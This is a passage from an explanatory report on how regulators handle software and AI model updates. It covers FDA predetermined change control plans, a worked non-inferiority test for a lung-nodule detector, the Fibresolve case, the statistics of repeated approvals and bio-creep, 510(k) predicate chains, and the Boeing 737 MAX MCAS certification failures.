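| Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance specifications tied to the intended use? | Probably, but the guidance sets no percentage. |

A cautious maker would file a new 510(k) unless the FDA had already authorised the retraining in a predetermined change control plan. A less cautious maker might call three percentage points insignificant and point out that a radiologist still reads every scan.

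The case is clearer under the EU's general rule, because a change in detection "could affect" performance, and the notified body decides what happens next. It is harder for an older device covered by MDCG 2020-3, because the maker has to decide whether new parameters in an unchanged network count as a changed algorithm. A programmer might say no because the code is identical, but a doctor who gets different answers from the same scan would probably say yes. If the new parameters do count as a changed algorithm, the maker must recertify the device under the current law before selling the new version.

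The medical update would probably get an outside review before release, while the car update might not. The medical tests concern performance in the intended use, whereas Regulation No. 156 concerns approved characteristics. Where an approval depends on a pass mark, a model can get worse without affecting the approval, as long as it still passes. Safety cases should narrow this gap, because a safety case that relies on a detection rate puts that rate in the file, and retraining makes the recorded rate out of date.

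### The maker's judgement, and what an identifier leaves out

In all of these systems, the maker is the first to classify a change. Even the EU's notified body sees a change only after the maker has decided that it could affect safety or performance. The maker has a reason to decide that it couldn't, since it can then release the update without new tests or a wait.

Under the UN guidance, authorities check afterwards by periodically auditing a sample of the maker's records, and they can also use production checks and market surveillance. These checks should catch a maker that skips assessments or describes a new function as a bug fix. They are much less likely to catch an honest mistake about a learned model. If the maker never tested the model separately on people pushing bicycles, its records would show the model improving from 90% to 93%, and an auditor would have no obvious reason to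 object.

The identifier does not help with this, because under the UN guidance the RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. If the maker classified the retrained model as having no effect on the approval, the old and new models would share one RXSWIN, and an inspector reading it could not tell which was installed. The hash in the register would differ, but it would also differ after a spelling correction in a menu, so it shows only that the software has changed, not whether the car will now brake for a cyclist it used to miss.

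Identifiers let an authority find every car with a faulty version, and let investigators establish which software was running before a crash. But the authority also needs a record of how behaviour changed. The maker could run both versions on the same examples and list the cases where the results differ. In the invented test, this list would include at least four cases that the old model found and the new one missed, which the net gain of 12 does not show. The regulation requires a record confirming that the update passed its checks, but does not require this comparison.

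One objection to stricter control is that reviewing every update would delay safety fixes. If a fault makes 500,000 cars brake late in the rain, a six-week review of the fix leaves them braking late for six more weeks. Reviewers would also spend much of their time on trivial changes and might then read the important ones less carefully. The FDA's exception for security-only changes reflects the same concern.

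The objection is convincing for security patches and for repairs that restore approved behaviour. It is weaker for retraining meant to improve a product that already works acceptably, because a few weeks' delay usually does little harm. When retraining fixes a dangerous fault, a rule could let the maker release it immediately and submit the comparison within days. For other retraining, the maker could send the comparison to the authority before release, and the authority could decide whether to look further, though most submissions would need no reply.

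Releasing updates quickly is also safer when the maker can reverse them quickly. Regulation No. 156 requires a car to restore the previous version or enter a safe state when an update fails or is interrupted during installation. It has no equivalent requirement for an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

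## Approving future changes in advance: medical AI

An authority can also review a change before it is made, as the FDA does when it authorises a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The maker later tests each new version itself against pass marks set in the plan. Listing a change in the plan avoids a later argument over whether it was significant, which the maker of the retrained nodule detector would face.

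### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Makers of AI devices expected to retrain their models repeatedly, and each significant retraining would have needed a new submission. The first plans emerged as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's client note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). No statute mentioned them at the time.

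Congress changed that on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker no longer needs a new 510(k) clearance or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes. It may also require labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

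Section 515C also requires a company seeking 510(k) clearance to compare its device with the version of an older device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the older device's plan. A later version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a further submission. Without this rule, companies could compare their products with a model that no regulator had examined.

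The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023, final guidance in December 2024 and a reissued version in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final text differed little from the draft, most noticeably in its title, which covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

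### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, so a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The guidance gives three kinds of change that may qualify. A maker might retrain the model on new data of the same type to improve its accuracy. It might extend the device to other inputs, such as the patient's age or scans from another manufacturer's machine. Or it might adapt the device to a particular group within the original patient population, once it has enough data on that group.

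The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers the data for training and testing. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.
- Retraining covers how the maker produces the new model.
- Performance evaluation covers the tests and the pass marks, which the maker must fix in advance.
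- Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, and how it monitors the device in use where that applies.

Every listed change must be traceable to a test in the protocol. The maker must produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. For example, if retraining could make a detector miss rare tumours, the manufacturer should identify that risk and the test that would reveal it.

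Some makers now use a language model to grade another model's answers, which regulators did not anticipate when they wrote the guidance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data, but doesn't specify how accurate a grading model has to be. A maker could pick the version that the grading model scores highest and then report that model's scores as evidence of improvement. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected this way, which seems a sensible minimum.

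### What a plan cannot cover

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A plan can cover making a nodule detector better at finding nodules, but not making it diagnose heart disease. The statute does not allow even slight changes to the intended use, although *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists them as acceptable. The FDA is a little more flexible about the indications for use, the more detailed statement of when and for whom a device is meant. For instance, it might accept a plan to use the device with an additional component.

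The plan must also state whether people or software will carry out the changes. The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software update the model automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. As of November 2024, however, it had not authorised any AI device that keeps learning while in use, according to its briefing for advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024).

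A maker may propose to adapt the device to individual sites or patients instead of giving every hospital the same update, but it must explain which local conditions justify the differences. Local adaptation could help a hospital with unusual patients or old scanners, but it makes the maker's evidence harder to apply, because a good average result across ten hospitals does not show that each hospital's version works.

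The FDA recommends that the label disclose that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should summarise current performance and the data supporting the change. The FDA also wants public summaries of the planned changes and their tests, without trade secrets.

If a change is not in the plan, the maker uses the ordinary tests to decide whether it needs a new submission. If the change is in the plan but the maker has not followed the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. If a retrained model fails its accuracy test, for example, the maker can abandon the new version without breaching the plan, because it doesn't have to make the changes it listed. But if the maker releases the failed version, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded",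 and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

A maker that wants a lower pass mark generally has to ask the FDA to authorise a modified plan. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes properly made under an existing plan, but the maker must summarise them in its next submission for the device.

This makes the maker's quality system, its procedures for designing and producing devices, more important than usual. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if manufacturing does not meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance for breaking those rules only if the violation is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. This difference comes from older parts of device law and is hard to justify here, since makers on both routes would be testing their own changes.

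### A plan for the nodule detector

Suppose the maker of a lung-nodule detector wants to retrain it without filing a new 510(k) each time. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of the nodules present. A much-shortened plan might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on new scans from the same types of scanner, at most twice a year. The network's design, its inputs and the intended use stay the same. |
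| Modification protocol | Test the new model on 618 scans with confirmed nodules, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if the results show that sensitivity is above 87%. Apply a similar test to false alarms. Send the same version to every hospital, with a notice to radiologists. |
| Impact assessment | Retraining should find more nodules but could make the model miss some it used to find. The sensitivity test limits that risk, and a radiologist still reads every scan. |

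The figure of 618 comes from a standard formula for what statisticians call a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 618

The margin is three percentage points, or 0.03. The factor 1.645 corresponds to at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity has fallen to 87%, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing one still at 90%. The product 0.9 × 0.1 measures how much results vary by chance when the detector finds nine nodules in ten.

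To pass, the new model has to find about 551 of the 618 nodules, or just over 89%. A score of 88% isn't enough, because a model with a true sensitivity of 87% could reach it fairly easily by luck. Even so, a model whose true sensitivity had fallen to 88.5% would pass about one time in three, which the plan permits because 88.5% is within the margin. An unchanged model would fail one time in five, and its maker would then have to keep the old version or collect more data.

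The test is expensive. If one scan in 20 contains a nodule, the maker needs about 12,400 scans to find 618 positive ones, and experts have to confirm the diagnoses. A margin of one point instead of three would require about 5,560 positive scans, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Makers therefore have a practical reason as well as a commercial one to ask for a wide margin. But a three-point drop means 30 more misses in every 1,000 patients with nodules, and the FDA has to decide how many additional misses are acceptable.

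The overall figure can also hide a drop in sensitivity on one type of nodule. If one nodule in ten is faint, the test set contains about 62 faint ones. Sensitivity on those could fall from 85% to 75% and lower the overall figure by only one point, well within the three-point margin. Applying the same margin to faint nodules alone would require about 875 of them. A plan could at least set a looser pass mark for faint nodules and list every nodule that the old model found and the new one missed.

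The calculation also treats the old model's 90% as exact. If that figure came from a study of 300 nodules, the true value could easily be three points higher or lower, which is as large as the margin. Running both models on the same scans would largely solve this.

### Fibresolve, a plan in use

One maker has published such a comparison. IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, before they resort to invasive tests. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024, with a plan for future changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, describes the first version and its successor.

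The change was larger than routine retraining. The first version used only the scan, while the second combines the old model with a new one of a different design that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out). If any of these is missing, the software uses only the old model.

Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

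| Result in 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The protocol required the new version to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out) above 80%. It also required the new version to be no more than ten points worse than the old one on either measure. The new version met both requirements. Its estimated gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1, so the data do not establish that it is better than the old version.

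A ten-point margin is generous for a device that starts at 41%. A successor at 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients the first version had found. The protocol based the margin on the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first version's performance, so a smaller original study would have justified a looser test. That seems backwards, because patients don't benefit from a smaller study.

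The result would also have met a three-point margin, with only 83 positive cases instead of 618, so the choice of margin did not matter. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients, so most of the chance variation from which patients were in the study cancelled out. Some of that agreement was automatic, because the second version ran the first for the 29 patients whose breathing measurement was missing.

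The maker also reused the patients from its original study, which Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. None of these patients had been in the training data, but each time a company tests on the same patients, it learns a little more about what scores well on them, and the results become a less reliable guide to new patients. The additional inputs also didn't help with the patients who were hardest to diagnose, those whose breathing was still good. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases in that group.

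Still, the plan did what Congress intended. It let the maker substantially improve the design without a new application, as long as the changed design passed a fixed test. Because the comparison was published, outsiders can also judge the margin.

### Few makers have a plan

Plans remain rare. Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found 794 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported. The first in their sample dates from the third quarter of 2023. That doesn't contradict Covington's account of plans in 2020, because the study didn't look at earlier years. The number rose sharply in 2024, mostly for heart and radiology devices, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*

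A Congressional Research Service brief from June 2026, quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, puts the total number of AI devices higher, at about 1,450. That total includes many devices that reached the market before plans existed, so the 5.4% better measures how often makers choose a plan.

Dabek's team also checked what information was available about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. The team worked from FDA databases, so an element missing from the public record may still be in the plan that the FDA reviewed. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device has only the public record, so for about one plan in ten it could not find out what the maker is allowed to change.

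The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers were still unidentified. One likely barrier is that, before selling the device, a maker has to know what it will want to change and commit to a test that may turn out to be too strict. A maker with a 510(k) device can also avoid a submission by judging that retraining is not a significant change. Because a plan is useful only for changes the maker considers significant, makers that tend to call their changes minor have less reason to apply for one.

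The newness of the final guidance is probably also part of the explanation. It was only a year old when the study period ended, and a company that started designing a device in 2022 could not have planned around it.

### The EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem in Article 43(4), which requires a new conformity assessment whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The article exempts changes that the provider predetermined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

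*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) suggests that this may contradict the Act's own definition of a modification as a change that affects compliance. The full definition mostly resolves the conflict, because it covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. A more serious problem is that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. One notified body might accept "periodic retraining on new data", while another might want the data sources, tests and pass marks that the FDA expects.

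Medical device law also still applies, and it defines reportable changes differently from the AI Act. Retraining that the maker planned in advance might need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need review by the notified body under device law, because it could affect the device's performance. An American plan replaces the submission the maker would otherwise file. The European exception is less useful to makers because it removes only one of two possible reasons for a review.

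No device maker has had to rely on it yet. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied its high-risk rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

Britain has moved closer to the American model. Its device regulator, the MHRA, worked with the FDA and Health Canada to publish principles for such plans in 2023, and has proposed adding the plans to British device rules. British and American officials at a conference in Boston also discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

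### When another company updates the model

A plan assumes that the maker controls its own model, but many devices that use generative AI will rely on a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The FDA discussed these devices with its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024 and November 2025.

The FDA described the difficulty in its briefing for the 2024 meeting. General-purpose models are not usually medical devices themselves, so the FDA does not normally regulate their developers. A device maker that uses such a model may be unable to find out how it works or what data went into it. Yet under the FDA's existing policy on off-the-shelf software, a maker that gives up control over a component remains responsible for the safety of the whole device.

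The briefing also warned that such a model could take a device beyond its intended use. If software meant to summarise a conversation between doctor and patient adds a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it is in effect diagnosing the patient.

Suppose a device uses an online language model to search hospital records for patients who may have heart failure, and the model's owner replaces the model with a newer version. Even if the owner tested the new model thoroughly and locked its parameters, the device may now flag different patients, although its maker has changed nothing. The maker's plan, if it has one, covers only changes that the maker specified and tested, so it does not cover this one. On a plain reading of the guidance, the maker would be selling a modified device without authorisation, perhaps unknowingly.

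A maker can prevent this with a contract that requires a fixed version of the model, advance notice of any replacement, and enough time to run both versions on the same patient records before switching. A maker that runs its own copy of an openly released model has more control. But most model owners eventually withdraw old versions, and then a maker that depends on one has to switch or take its device off the market.

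If a plan listed replacing the model as one of its changes, the maker would find it much harder to describe the change in advance than to test the result. Nobody outside the model's owner knows how the next version will differ, and the owner may not know either. To test the result, the maker would need a set of records with known diagnoses and a pass mark for sensitivity, as for the nodule detector. This test works best for a device with a narrow output, such as a yes or no on heart failure, because a device that writes free text can go wrong in ways that no single percentage can measure.

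In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on these questions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper makes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. According to Covington, it starts from the position that the device maker must evaluate the finished device. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let the maker detect and respond to an update to someone else's model. The amount of evidence needed for a change might depend on the device's risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that this risk depends partly on how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision.

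The paper also suggests a voluntary master file. The model's developer would give the FDA information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. This would save dozens of device makers from each having to get the same information from one developer. But the FDA might then know more about the model than the company responsible for the device does. The file would also go out of date with every new version unless the developer updated it, and the FDA would have little power to require updates under a voluntary scheme.

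The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would work poorly when a supplier changes a model without notice, because patients would be exposed to the new version before anyone had checked it. It would be safer to let a plan include model replacements only if the device maker can keep the old version running until the new one has passed its checks. Some suppliers would refuse to guarantee that, and their models would be unsuitable for higher-risk devices.

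The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper took more than five years to become final guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could also be years away.

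## How approved small changes add up

An update can pass its test and still make a product slightly worse, because most tests allow a small loss in performance. Suppose a detector finds 90% of lung nodules, and its maker may release any update whose detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates that each lose the full 2 points would all comply with the rule, but together they would lower the detection rate to 80%, so the detector would miss 200 of every 1,000 nodules instead of 100.

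Comparing every version with the original keeps small losses from adding up. With the same allowance, no version should fall below 88%, however many updates follow. The invented plan for a nodule detector works this way, since its pass mark stays at 87%. IMVARIA's real protocol for Fibresolve also has a fixed floor, but it is low enough that a series of updates could reduce sensitivity by up to 11 percentage points.

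Comparing every update with the original version can also block changes that users want. If radiologists ignore the detector because it raises too many false alarms, they might welcome a version that halves the false alarms but lowers sensitivity by 3 points. A rule that sensitivity may fall no more than 2 points below the original would block that version.

The patients in the original test may also differ from those at sites where the model is later used. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) examined models that detect a collapsed lung and measured their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUC fell by as much as 0.18 at new sites. Retraining on local data raised it by up to 0.23, but the retrained models did significantly worse at the original site. A regulator that judged updates by performance at the original site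 would reject such an update, while one that considered only the new site would miss the loss at the original one.

### Six ways to approve a series of updates

Statisticians call this kind of drift "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to prove that it is not much worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to medical AI after the FDA published its first discussion paper on planned changes. In their simulations, a maker keeps proposing new versions, and a fixed policy approves or rejects each one using patient data collected after the proposal. An update is acceptable if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other by no more than 5 points.

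Four of the six policies compared are simple. One never approves an update, and another approves them all. The other two run an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate. One compares the candidate version with the latest approved version, and the other compares it with the original.

The remaining two policies compare each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and reject it as soon as it fails one comparison. They also limit errors across the whole series. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so their count includes drift that isn't visible in any single step.

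Under the stricter of these policies, the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds must not exceed 0.2. Each candidate's tests use up part of this budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests leave the window. A maker that proposed one version per round and split the budget evenly would test each version at an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%.

The other policy lets the maker earn more budget by proving that an approved version is better than the previous benchmark. It rewards new benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could collect approvals by alternating between two equally good versions.

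The table gives average sensitivity across 50 runs of three scenarios. In the first, each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the measure that falls alternates from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the maker retrains the same model on a growing dataset.

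| Policy | Gradual decline: final version | Rise, then ups and downs: final version | Growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
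| Compare with all versions, earned error budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, when updates were compared only with the latest version, performance fell by about 7 points after roughly nine approved updates. Comparing with the original prevented this decline but worked badly in the second scenario, because once the device had improved well beyond its starting point, the maker could release much worse versions that still beat the original. The two policies that checked every approved version worked well in both scenarios.

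Feng and colleagues designed the first scenario to produce drift, and real makers seldom propose one worse version after another. When good and bad proposals alternated, comparing with the latest version gave the best final result. But a well-meaning maker can still cause drift by dropping an expensive input, simplifying its model or fitting its training data too closely. Comparing with the latest version is safe only while most proposals are good, which is what the policy is supposed to check.

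Error control also slows improvement. In the third scenario, all the policies that ran tests ended at about 95% sensitivity, but the two with error budgets averaged 1.5 to 2 points lower along the way. Approving everything did best there because most proposals were improvements.

The guarantees fail when patients or clinical practice change so much that the ranking of the versions keeps shifting. In a simulation of that case, the policy with a fixed budget averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating, because bad versions looked good at times. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. It can also have the software decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. In tests, the software declined more often when drops in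 performance were common.

No automatic policy in the original study could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. Feng and colleagues therefore suggested that human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. That seems sensible, especially because experts can weigh trade-offs that a fixed margin would rule out.

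### Why repeated attempts produce false passes

Even a strict test becomes weaker when a maker can take it many times. If a test passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided the results are independent. The plan for the nodule detector would allow 20 attempts in ten years. By discarding the failures and releasing the version that passed, the maker could release an unacceptable version without cheating.

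The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. Allowing each of 20 tests an error rate of 0.25% keeps the total below 5%. But each test would then need about 1,330 scans with nodules, by the same formula that gave 618.

Reusing the same test cases, as IMVARIA did for Fibresolve, makes false passes even more likely. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. They started with the best possible model, so every modification made it worse. A simulated maker then tried 50 modifications on the same 100 cases. Each test had a 10% error rate, and the maker learned only whether the modification had passed. After a pass, the maker made further changes in the same direction.

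In one simulation, the maker won approval for at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Procedures that corrected for repeated testing held the chance of any bad approval to 10%. The better ones pass a successful test's share of that 10% on to later tests and account for how similar successive versions are. In a second simulation, in which most updates were good, the maker won approval for an average of two of 15 updates with a plain Bonferroni correction and 5.5 with the best new procedure.

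Choosing the best of several candidates can also produce false passes. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, checked how often updates that scored higher on validation data failed to improve on data held back from the start. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of these updates failed to improve. The failure rate was 38% to 64% for updates that had gained half a point or less in validation, and at most 4% for those that had gained more than two points.

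Sunaryono's stricter rule uses one part of the data to select an update and another to test it. The update is accepted only if the low end of the estimated gain exceeds a set margin. The rule cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but it also rejects some small but real improvements. The study counts ties as false improvements, so not all the blocked updates would have done harm.

The rule for passing a test also matters. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) distinguishes between two rules for releasing a model. The first allows release unless a test finds a statistically significant drop in performance, while the second requires evidence that any drop is within a set tolerance. The first rule is easier to pass with a small test, because few examples rarely produce a significant result. It would have allowed the release of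 the retrained pedestrian detector that found 30 of 40 hard cases where its predecessor found 34. Under the second rule, the maker would keep the existing model until it had better evidence.

### Chains of comparator devices

The FDA calls the older device in a 510(k) comparison the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and critics call the resulting drift "predicate creep".

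*Left to Their Own Devices* traces a chain of predicates in diagnostic software. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS system, which tested for illicit drugs. That system was the predicate for the BioPlex 2200 software, cleared in 2005, which helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. The BioPlex software was in turn the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, cleared in 2008, which helps identify where a cancer began. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database. Each step looked like a modest change in method, but together the two steps led from drug screening to cancer diagnosis.

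A limit on lost sensitivity would not catch this drift in purpose and technology. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, partly attributes the drift to unclear definitions of "intended use" and "indications for use", which let applicants interpret the terms generously. It also points out that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new safety hazards compared with its predicate and works at least as well. A flaw in the predicate can therefore carry over. The paper cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices relied on a predicate that had been recalled.

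*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k), and the researchers could identify the main predicate for 155. Those 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) used AI themselves. Dozens of AI devices therefore entered the market by comparison with the other 50 predicates, which were conventional products.

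The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. If every earlier predicate had also been on the market for 2.2 years, a chain reaching back 22 years would have ten links. The study traced only one step, so the real chains may have fewer or more links. Pai (2021) observed in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that such chains make it hard to reconstruct how a device's equivalence was established.

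Faster review gives device makers a good reason to find a predicate. Almarie and colleagues found a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) devices, compared with 372 days for De Novo devices, which have no predicate.

These figures don't prove that longer chains produce worse devices. FDA reviewers examine each new device, and they can ask for performance data as well as a comparison with an earlier device. But outsiders can seldom check for a gradual decline, because only 29.2% of the 2024 summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity. The law on change control plans keeps unreviewed versions out of these chains, but it doesn't limit the number of reviewed devices in a chain.

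### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities also approve new products as changes to old ones. Boeing's first 737 received its type certificate in 1967, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending that certificate. Under the FAA's "changed product rule", which governs such amendments, a significant change has to meet the latest safety standards as far as practicable, while a lesser one can rely on older standards. When the FAA tightened the rule, years before it approved the MAX, the US Department of Transportation explained that fewer products were completely new designs and more combined multiple changes to approved ones.

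The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which altered its handling at steep nose angles. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS was meant for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where one sensor measuring the wing's angle to the air could trigger it. The maximum movement rose to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

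The FAA chartered an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (October 2019), covers several different failures.

The panel found that the changed-product process did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems work together, or human factors. Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Boeing had also used the changed product rule to press the FAA to relax requirements for crew alerts, which matter when a pilot faces several alarms at once.

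In a separate failure, Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about MCAS, as Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported. The growth of MCAS made this more dangerous, because an engineer who knew only the early description would have thought the system was much weaker than it was.

The panel also criticised delegation, under which a manufacturer's employees do part of the certification on the FAA's behalf. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS left the agency unable to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. It also cited "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the delegated work. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate (Elias, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*,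 2021).

The MAX is only partly a case of small changes adding up, because its reliance on a single sensor was a design error that a thorough safety analysis should have caught even in a completely new aircraft. But comparing the final MCAS with the version first described to the FAA, instead of reviewing its revisions one by one, would have revealed a fourfold increase in how far it could move the tail. The regulator needs both descriptions to make that comparison, and no rule about changes can guarantee it will have them if the manufacturer withholds one.

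Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act strengthened oversight of delegated work, required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, ordered an independent review of Boeing's delegated unit and protected whistleblowers, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The US Department of Transportation proposed that holders of new and amended certificates for large aeroplanes submit safety-critical information and keep disclosing it afterwards. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria for analysing flight controls and other systems more consistent from September of that year.

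Reform of the changed product rule has taken longer. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA had aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still advising the agency, making 28 recommendations in its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

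At present, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate if a proposed change is so extensive that the FAA must investigate compliance almost from scratch. The committee's most relevant recommendation is that the FAA instead compare the resulting aircraft with a "reference type design", so that a modest change could require a new certificate because of the many changes before it. The committee would also require the FAA to consider all relevant earlier design changes when deciding whether a change is significant, although existing guidance already mentions them.

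Much depends on which earlier design a change is compared with. If it is the most recently approved model, an aircraft family could move further and further from its original design through small changes. Comparing it with an older model would reveal the accumulated change, but could also force manufacturers to seek a new certificate for improvements that make an old design safer.

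## Monitoring products in service and withdrawing them

Exemptions, safety cases and change control plans all leave some questions open until the product is in use on the road or in the clinic. For this reason, RDW wants monthly reports from Tesla, and Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to report critical events.

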